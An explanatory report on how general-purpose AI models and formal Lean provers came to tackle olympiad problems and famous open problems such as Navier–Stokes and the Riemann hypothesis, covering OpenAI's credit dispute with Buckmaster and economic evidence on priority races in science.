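| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two systems, one for Lean proofs and one for geometry | Advanced version of a general-purpose model, with extra training | Experimental general-purpose reasoning model |
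| Training data | For AlphaProof, code and mathematical text, human-written Lean proofs and about 80 million formal problems | Reasoning and theorem-proving data; curated solutions, perhaps for lookup | Curated mathematical data, not described further |
| Harness | Human translators, Gemini's guesses at answers, tree search | Parallel solutions, general hints on olympiad problems | Several agents in parallel, no tools |
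| Compute | Two to three days for each AlphaProof solution; a full curve for past problems | Within the 4.5-hour sessions; total amount undisclosed | Within the 4.5-hour sessions; total amount undisclosed |

Terence Tao used the example of students to make the same point in his warning about comparisons, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes at length. He imagined a team leader who gives them several days, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets them work together or suggests promising approaches. The 2024 pipeline had the extra days and the rewritten questions. The 2025 models had neither, but both models had something like teamwork, and Gemini also had hints.

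It seems fair to describe the 2025 entrants as general-purpose models that their developers had prepared for mathematics. They were much more general than AlphaProof, which could not read problems written in ordinary language. But Brown's claim that OpenAI's entrant was not "an IMO-specific model" is weaker than it sounds, because a model can be useful for many tasks and still have been heavily prepared for one of them.

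### What became of the specialised systems?

Of the two systems from 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 came closest to being absorbed into Gemini, which solved the geometry problem in the 2025 exam without it. Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi, who had led AlphaGeometry 2's development, were both on the team behind the Gemini entry, so Google kept their expertise. Google said that it was still making progress on both AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and that it expected to combine fluent language with formal checking in future. Its 2025 entry did not use the hand translation or the days of extra time that the 2024 systems had needed.

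Other developers' formal provers have done well. On the 2025 Putnam, a twelve-problem competition for North American undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven problems, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports these results and also reports that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Aristotle combines a model trained to search for Lean proofs with a separate process that reasons in ordinary language. Harmonic lets the public use it through an API.

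Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Other systems work more like assistants. Two experts used Numina-Lean-Agent to help write a Lean proof of the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and Mistral's open-source Leanstral is meant for people putting research mathematics into Lean.

If general-purpose models keep improving, a developer may need much less of this machinery. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) compares two agents that used language models to write Lean proofs. The elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The basic agent, which simply alternated between having a language model write a proof and having Lean check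 it, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. On these problems, the elaborate design saved money but solved nothing that the basic one couldn't, and both agents needed Lean.

Cost may also explain why researchers still build small provers. A laboratory that wants to check thousands of routine lemmas may not want to pay for a frontier model. The full titles of *Pythagoras-Prover* (June 2026) and *NanoProof* (October 2026) both refer to the provers' efficiency.

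Google's AlphaEvolve combined general-purpose and specialised approaches from the start. Gemini models write and alter computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions are then altered further. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. Gemini is general-purpose, but AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answer. Google's AI co-mathematician is also built around a general-purpose model and is designed to work alongside research mathematicians.

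### Lean as the checker for general-purpose models

Lean predates today's language models and is not an AI model. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that he began it in 2013 at Microsoft, where engineers used such tools to show that software had no bugs. Doing so could cost ten times as much as writing the software, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. Language models can now write much of the formal code.

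A small program called the kernel does the checking. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

This independence matters most when a proof is too long for people to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence"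 in the proof.

The announcement also shows why the tests of generality are still needed. As IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out, it did not identify the version of Claude, so other researchers cannot tell which model to use to try to repeat the result.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example of a mismatch. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless author might write it in Lean for all natural numbers. Lean would accept this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A different mistake could make a theorem much easier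 than the original, and then a valid proof would be worth very little.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but this is harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most difficult ones. In a similar dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, de Moura said that outsiders had confirmed the Lean proof with checkers they had built, while mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answered the original question.

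Companies with general-purpose models and companies with specialised provers now produce similar kinds of work. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years on this, and de Moura said AI had done it in 11 days. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Axiom's proof of the classification shows that a specialist company can still compete on a similarly ambitious task.

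OpenAI, which had turned down a Lean contest in 2025, adopted Lean once it was producing more mathematics than people could readily check. In October 2026 it published 722 papers, roughly 300 of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches.

### Outside mathematics

General-purpose models have displaced specialised ones less where the problem is not naturally one of text. Predicting a protein's structure, for example, means working out the three-dimensional positions of its atoms from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, uses a network designed for this task and trained on structures that biologists had found by experiment. A general-purpose model can explain the biology or write the code to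 run AlphaFold, but the specialised model still predicts the structure.

Checking results also takes longer in biology. Lean can reject a false proof without a new experiment, so a model can practise on millions of problems. No similar tool can confirm that a new protein structure is correct, and a laboratory may need months to do so. The training methods that made general-purpose models so good at mathematics are therefore harder to use in biology. Brown himself told Sequoia Capital that narrow AI can far surpass general-purpose AI in certain domains, and that the two could work well together.

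### Why did developers switch?

One reason to prefer a general-purpose model is that a company can reuse the investment. According to Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof needed about 180,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 45 days, to translate its training problems and learn from them. The resulting system could only prove theorems in Lean. By contrast, Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, wrote that Google's programming result "builds directly" on its olympiad entry of two months earlier. OpenAI's researchers said they had used the same infrastructure as the company's other projects and had used, or planned to use, their techniques in other systems.

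Development time is another reason to favour general-purpose models. Before joining this project, Brown had worked on poker, and he and Wei had both worked on the board game Diplomacy. Those systems took years to build. Brown thought this was no longer a good use of time, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that a specialised system might be out of date by the time it was finished.

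It is less clear that general-purpose models perform better. Between 2024 and 2025 the best score rose from 28 to 35, and the time fell from days to hours. But the exams were different, and a company can finish sooner by running more chips in parallel, so these figures don't show that the newer method was more efficient. Aristotle also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems while using Lean. Better performance can explain why developers were able to switch, but a developer who wanted only the gold medal could have stayed with formal proofs.

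A general-purpose gold was also more impressive. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* judged OpenAI's achievement probably more meaningful because of the company's claims about its generality, even though the scores were the same and only Google's was official. OpenAI had good reason to emphasise generality, whether or not it had affected the design. Prestige could also explain the rumoured reluctance of DeepMind's formal-proof team to compete in 2025.

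Still, the return to Lean in 2026 suggests that prestige was not the main consideration, since developers who cared mostly about appearing general would have had little reason to bring specialised software back for their most ambitious results. They also have a commercial reason to combine general-purpose models with specialised software. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech business article, describes companies' hopes of selling AI that can guarantee the behaviour of chips, aircraft software and the control systems of nuclear power stations. Customers for such AI would need a general-purpose model to understand what they want and a formal checker to show that they got it.

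## Did rivalry set off the 2026 race to solve famous open problems?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, one of the ambitious results that developers checked with Lean in 2026, is the best test of whether rivalry drives this kind of research. At the olympiad, outsiders had to guess the companies' motives from their behaviour, whereas this time OpenAI said what had prompted the work. It had aimed a new model at the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. But the rumours can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had already been publishing solutions to open problems for months.

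### Results before the rumours

In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but OpenAI's model showed that it can grow faster than that. OpenAI said it had found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

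By 4 August the company had published ten more results, from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes, and solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. People at OpenAI worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000.

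Anthropic was doing similar work, and in August it announced progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. An unreleased version of Claude had increased the proportion of these zeros proven to lie on the line. After a first attempt failed, Anthropic's employees had told the model to "believe in yourself". Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that Claude spent a day and a half on the task, coordinating about 60 subagents and producing 31 million tokens.

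Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, had also used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That conjecture proposed a simple test for whether one set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another.

Google was less prominent. When Axios surveyed the field in early September, it still cited the olympiad as its example of Google's progress. However, Google DeepMind had announced new solutions to old problems in fluid dynamics a year earlier, so OpenAI was not the first AI developer to take an interest in fluids.

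The two companies' results came close together, but this would probably have happened without any rivalry, since both companies' models were improving quickly and anyone with such a model could try it on a list of open problems. To separate the effect of rivalry from that of better models, we need a case where one company is known to have reacted to news about the other.

### What is the Navier–Stokes problem?

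For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the Navier–Stokes equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (honey has more than water), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid keeps its volume.

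Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a blowup, or singularity, in which the speed somewhere becomes infinite after a finite time. This can't happen in real water, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer described the fluid properly. Viscosity tends to prevent blowups by smoothing out the motion. When the viscosity ν is zero, the equations become the Euler equations, which are usually studied as a step toward the harder problem.

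The problem is called unforced when f is zero and forced when it isn't. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a solution to any of four versions. Versions A and B say that an unforced flow stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Versions C and D say that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. This leaves A and B open, because a fluid could break down under some force and still stay smooth without one.

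Allowing a force doesn't by itself make the problem easy, because the force must be smooth. If you choose a motion whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and let f be whatever balances the two sides, f will normally become infinite too, so it won't be smooth.

A much simpler example shows the difficulty. Suppose a number u changes over time as u = 1/(1 − t), so that it becomes infinite at t = 1. Its rate of change, du/dt, is 1/(1 − t)². If the equation is du/dt = −u + f, the force f must be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite. If the equation is du/dt = u² + f, then du/dt and u² cancel and f is zero. Navier–Stokes has a term that damps the motion, a bit like −u, and one through which the motion amplifies itself, a bit like u². The hard part is finding a flow whose large terms cancel well enough to leave only a smooth force.

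Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The combination blew up as they wanted, but the combined force was no longer smooth. By 2023 they had used this method to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force.

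Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, set out to make the force smooth. They worked in a personal capacity and used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a breakthrough on 15 August, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They then began turning the barely readable, machine-written argument into a proper paper.

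### How did OpenAI get its proof?

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the effort to Tuesday 1 September, when its researchers heard the rumours. It says they were also prompted by a model, in training since 28 August, that was doing far better than earlier ones on the company's benchmarks. OpenAI set this model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

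The system consisted of many copies of the model, called agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. OpenAI gave some groups versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and gave others versions C and D. The system first solved an easier problem, with nearly 100 agents taking about 50 hours to show that solutions of the unforced Euler equations can blow up.

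OpenAI then decided Navier–Stokes was its most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

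The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them had started, so the first ones started between Tuesday morning and Wednesday morning, within about a day of OpenAI hearing the rumours. The Euler agents took 50 hours. If they started at the same time as the rest, at most 38 hours remained for the enlarged Navier–Stokes effort. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

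The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI generated for all the problems it tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. OpenAI's own computing cost would have been different, but Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, also put the cost at several million dollars. At public prices, the Navier–Stokes work cost about 3,000 times as much as the ten August results combined.

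The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards while stretching into a long, thin shape. Its core shrinks and speeds up without limit, but the total energy stays finite because less and less fluid is moving so fast. The fluid starts at rest, so the force is needed to get it moving.

### Does the proof hold?

Outsiders have confirmed the Lean code, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the proof answers the question that mathematicians cared about. OpenAI has a strong case under the wording of the prize. The official problem statement, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, explicitly allows a force in versions C and D. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". He called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

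Many specialists had been more interested in how a fluid behaves with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming a blowup in that case, which would answer this question too. But they had not released a file of numerical data needed for one key step, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

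The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. Even if a journal had printed OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have considered it before September 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

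By early December, human experts were still less sure of the Navier–Stokes proof than of Alpöge's Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". It therefore seems that OpenAI has very probably proved versions C and D, but that the mathematical community has not yet formally accepted the proof.

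### What do Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute?

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler proof shortly before midnight on Monday 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own proof about twelve hours later. Buckmaster also released a statement about his dealings with the company.

He says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on Thursday 3 September because he suspected the rumour was about him. The reply was that details of his work would help the two sides avoid competing. On Sunday 6 September he had two calls with OpenAI, in which Bubeck took part, and learned that the company had a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. By his account, OpenAI offered either to publish the day after he and Alpöge did, or to let him alone write the paper presenting its result. He refused both. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports his claim that, when he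 threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

OpenAI describes the same contact as an attempt to be fair. It says the rumour led it to believe that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered a joint announcement that recognised their priority. It learned only then that they had solved forced Euler instead. Hindustan Times reported that Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory".

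| | Buckmaster | OpenAI | What others can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the work? | OpenAI sent its first prompt after news of the pair's progress had reached it | A rumour and a much better model; it learned later whom the rumour concerned | Both sides put the start after the rumour |
| Why try a forced version? | Hardly anyone else was working on it, so he suspected a tip | Different groups of agents tried all four versions | The forced route was in published papers and the official problem statement |
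| Did the pair's Codex drafts help? | He doesn't know; he asked about training and got no answer | No; it at first could not exclude an indirect effect | Nobody has shown that they helped, and the investigation that ruled it out was OpenAI's own |
| Why leave out Alpöge? | Bubeck wanted him off the paper because he works for Anthropic | Bubeck thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's proof | Both sides agree that his employer was the obstacle |
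| Who was first? | He claims Euler, not Navier–Stokes | It concedes forced Euler and claims Navier–Stokes | There is little disagreement here |

The suspicion about forcing is reasonable but hard to prove. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck said its Euler proof was completely different. Both groups could have taken the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were public. A system that tried every version of the problem would have tried the forced ones without anyone's advice.

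But this doesn't explain why OpenAI put so much effort into the forced versions. Buckmaster alleges that the company concentrated on them after hearing about his work, as Scientific American also reported. His email of 3 September could be informative without naming the problem, since he is known for his work on fluids. OpenAI says it chose Navier–Stokes because of the Euler solution. The Euler agents needed about 50 hours, so their solution probably arrived on the Thursday or Friday, around the same time as Buckmaster's email, and either could have influenced the decision.

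OpenAI has changed its answer about user data. On 8 September, Mark Chen told reporters that neither people nor AI systems had searched user data (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). In its written account, the company repeated this but said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. After an internal investigation, OpenAI ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training data, Hindustan Times reports.

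The later statement may well be true. The model had been in training only since 28 August, and a few drafts among trillions of words would not normally teach a model a proof. But only OpenAI knows what went into the training data, so outsiders have to take its word for it. Buckmaster said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

### What happened after Navier–Stokes?

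On 6 October OpenAI published the 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Hindustan Times reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group it published. The average result needed a small fraction of the computing power spent on Navier–Stokes. The AI newsletter thezvi (2026) puts it at about three hours of compute per solution, usually from a single prompt. The prompt told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was "open".

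Some of these results were as striking as the Navier–Stokes proof. One showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip of fixed width, whereas earlier methods could only rule them out in a region that keeps narrowing. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for it. Another was a faster method for multiplying two n × n matrices, or grids of numbers. For large n, the best known method had needed about n^2.37 steps, and OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25. This doesn't yet make computers faster, because the new method saves time only on impractically large matrices.

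Rumours had an effect this time too. In the days before the release, mathematicians who had heard that something big was coming rushed to publish their own AI-assisted work in case OpenAI had solved the same problems. Anthropic and OpenAI caused this just by being known to have powerful models.

Anthropic followed on 20 November, when Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing that technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

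The organisations certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The organisations also worked from an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

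Anthropic put Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in August, before OpenAI's release on 6 October, so the release probably did not prompt the effort. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that Alpöge had been planning for the problem since he was a student. The timeline he published for the proof begins on the day of the release, but its first entry names a particular mathematical tool, so he probably already had a plan.

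The announcement came later than a race for priority would suggest. Alpöge says everything came together late on Sunday 15 November, when he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. He then waited until Friday, the day after the company's shares began trading, because there was "a constraint to respect". Anthropic seems to have cared more about its stock-market listing than about a few days' head start, even though OpenAI had published a partial result on the same problem the previous month. Alpöge denied any cynical reason for the timing and said he could not bear to wait longer.

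### What can the rumour explain?

The rumour had very little to do with whether OpenAI would try its models on famous problems. The company had published the unit-distance disproof in May, and in August it described testing on open problems as a normal part of developing a model. In October it released results from a far larger set of problems. By then, an independent group of mathematicians had asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and OpenAI replied that these evaluations were important for developing scientific tools. Even without the rumour, somebody at the company would very likely have tried the new model on a Millennium Prize Problem soon after it began to improve so quickly.

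The rumour does explain why OpenAI started when it did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI started within about a day, using a model that had been in training for less than a week. If it had only wanted to measure what the model could do, it could have waited for training to finish. The October results presumably came from the same model or a later version, so without the rumour OpenAI might still have tried Navier–Stokes within a few weeks.

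Still, a rumour can change what a company does without any rivalry. Hearing that somebody has used AI to solve a problem suggests that AI may be able to solve it, which makes trying more worthwhile even for a company that doesn't care who is first. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. OpenAI had this reason, as well as a competitive one, to try the Millennium problems.

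The haste is stronger evidence of rivalry. The problems had been open for decades, so a few days mattered only because of the wish to publish before or alongside somebody else. OpenAI did offer to recognise the pair's priority, which suggests that it was not simply trying to beat them. But matching Anthropic is also a way of competing, because OpenAI would look as if it had fallen behind if people believed that only Anthropic's models could solve a Millennium problem.

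OpenAI was reacting to a false rumour that Anthropic had solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved forced Euler, a different problem, and Anthropic as a company was not involved. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reports that one post predicting that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes got 3.4 million views over a weekend, though every specific in it was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge published earlier than they wanted to because they knew that OpenAI was working on a related problem. They would otherwise have spent weeks making the Euler paper readable, and Buckmaster apologised for its state, calling it "AI slop".

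The amount of compute is the hardest part to attribute to rivalry. OpenAI started the first agents because of the rumour, and it says the Euler success persuaded it to expand the Navier–Stokes effort to 10,000 agents. Expanding would have made sense even without competitors, because the success showed the model could handle closely related mathematics. But OpenAI also thought the people behind the rumour had already solved Navier–Stokes, which gave it a reason to spend heavily at once instead of running fewer agents for longer.

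How much the rumour sped up the proof also depends on the size of the effort. If OpenAI had included Navier–Stokes among its 4,000 problems and given it three hours like the others, the model might well have failed, and the company might not have tried again for some time. In that case, the rumour brought the proof forward by much more than a few weeks. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing a dated record of how many agents it assigned to each problem, and by testing whether its model can solve Navier–Stokes with the resources it gave the other problems.

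## Why does being first pay, and what do models of races predict?

At public prices, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes cost more than six times the $1 million prize, which the company says it will not claim. Its reward for being first must come from something else, perhaps new customers, investors or recruits, or a better position inside the company for the researchers responsible. The evidence for these rewards is patchy. Economists have measured the value of being first more carefully in biology, and their models predict how competitors behave when the first to finish gets most of the credit.

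### What does a first earn?

The best evidence is about customers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares ratings on LM Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers, with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Models within 150 rating points of the leader accounted for 70% of the tokens matched to a rated model. That gap is fairly wide, as users prefer the leader's answer about seven times in ten when a model is 150 points behind. Customers therefore seem to want a model near the top, but not necessarily the one in first place. Usage also became more spread out between January 2025 and August 2026, as the effective number of developers, a count that gives more weight to heavily used ones, rose by a factor of 2.7.

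This is only a correlation, since a better model will attract both votes and customers even if no customer looks at the leaderboard. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and it chooses the model for some requests automatically. A high rating is also different from a headline milestone, so the data can't show whether olympiad gold brought in customers. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of AI tools, which suggests that companies expect buyers to care about scores, though buyers may not.

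The claim that being first pays off with investors rests mostly on assertion. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) states that benchmark design has consequences for investment, regulation and public understanding, but its data are on what professionals earn for AI training and evaluation work. The estimate that Deep Blue brought IBM $200 million of publicity came without an explanation of how it was calculated. Anthropic announced the Riemann proof the day after its shares began trading, which suggests that somebody thought the news could affect investors, but doesn't show how large the effect would be. A better test would compare share prices or funding terms just before and after an unexpected announcement.

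TechCrunch's suggestion that public leadership helps with hiring is plausible but untested. A company could test it by comparing how many candidates accepted its offers before and after a result.

A team's standing inside its company is the hardest reward for outsiders to observe. A team that achieves a first could presumably ask for more staff and computing power. OpenAI's three-person olympiad team had a lot of help from colleagues, but that came before the medal, so it doesn't show what the medal earned them. Internal records of which teams got computing power, and when, could settle the question.

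### What is priority worth in science?

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that a scientist's only property right in a discovery is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it. Under the priority rule, most of this recognition goes to whoever publishes first. The rule encourages scientists to work hard and disclose their findings. How fiercely they race should depend on how much the runner-up loses.

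*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the rewards for publishing first using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure there before publication, but the archive keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. All the teams in a race had finished the work, so the difference in their rewards is mostly due to the order of publication.

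The losing papers got 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Even so, the races were far from winner-take-all, because the loser still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%, less than the laboratory it beat. If attention works the same way in AI, being first is worth less to a small company than to OpenAI or Google.

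Biologists greatly overestimated the stakes of losing a race. In a survey, 822 authors put the chance of losing one between submission and publication at 27% on average, but the archive's records showed 3%. They also expected a 59% citation penalty. People decide how hard to race based on what they believe is at stake. AI companies could be overestimating the value of being first in the same way, particularly if nobody has measured it.

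### Does racing lower the quality of the work?

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a second study of the same archive, starts from a model in which researchers choose how long to develop a project. More time improves the work but gives a rival more chance to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that researchers will rush the most important work and do it worst.

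Hill and Stein could test this because the archive records how well each structure fits the experimental data, a measure of quality that doesn't depend on whether the protein is interesting. To estimate a project's potential, they predicted its citations from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. The high-potential projects were about four percentage points more likely to end in a race, from a base of about 6%. Teams finished them two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

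Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. Controlling for the size of the molecule reduced the estimated effect on quality by only 10%, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein used the structural-genomics consortia as a comparison group. The consortia receive public funding to map many kinds of protein and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so their scientists have less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. Subtracting their decline leaves a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the consortia may compete a little too.

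They also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with either a small or a large chance of a rival. Those with a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of checks they would make before submission. Answers about an imaginary project are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the effect went in the same direction, and results were similar in most of the other fields they surveyed.

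Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure.

Whether the same would happen in AI depends on three conditions that Hill and Stein set out. Competitors must agree on which projects are most promising, and they clearly do for the Millennium problems. Finishing second must carry a meaningful penalty, and AI companies seem to believe it does. Spending longer on the work must also make it better. The last condition is doubtful for a proof in Lean, because a rushed proof that passes the checker is as valid as any other. Buckmaster and Alpöge's hurried Euler paper was hard to read, but somebody can rewrite it without finding the proof again. By contrast, a biologist who wants a better structure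 usually has to start almost from scratch. Rushing is likely to do more harm when a company is testing whether a product is dependable, because the tests take time and a missed fault may not be found until customers are using the product.

### A contest in numbers

A simple contest model shows why companies might race even when they would all be better off holding back. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs or rewards.

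Two developers each have 10 units of effort. They compete for a headline prize worth 40, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total headline effort. Any effort a developer doesn't spend on the headline goes into other research, which yields 2 per unit. If one developer spends x and its rival spends y, the first can expect:

40 × x/(x + y) + 2 × (10 − x)

Each developer will increase x as long as another unit adds more to its expected prize than the 2 it gives up. A little more effort raises the expected prize by 40y/(x + y)² per unit. When both spend 5, this is 200/100 = 2, so neither has a reason to change. Each then has an even chance of the prize, worth 20, and earns 10 from other research, for a total of 30.

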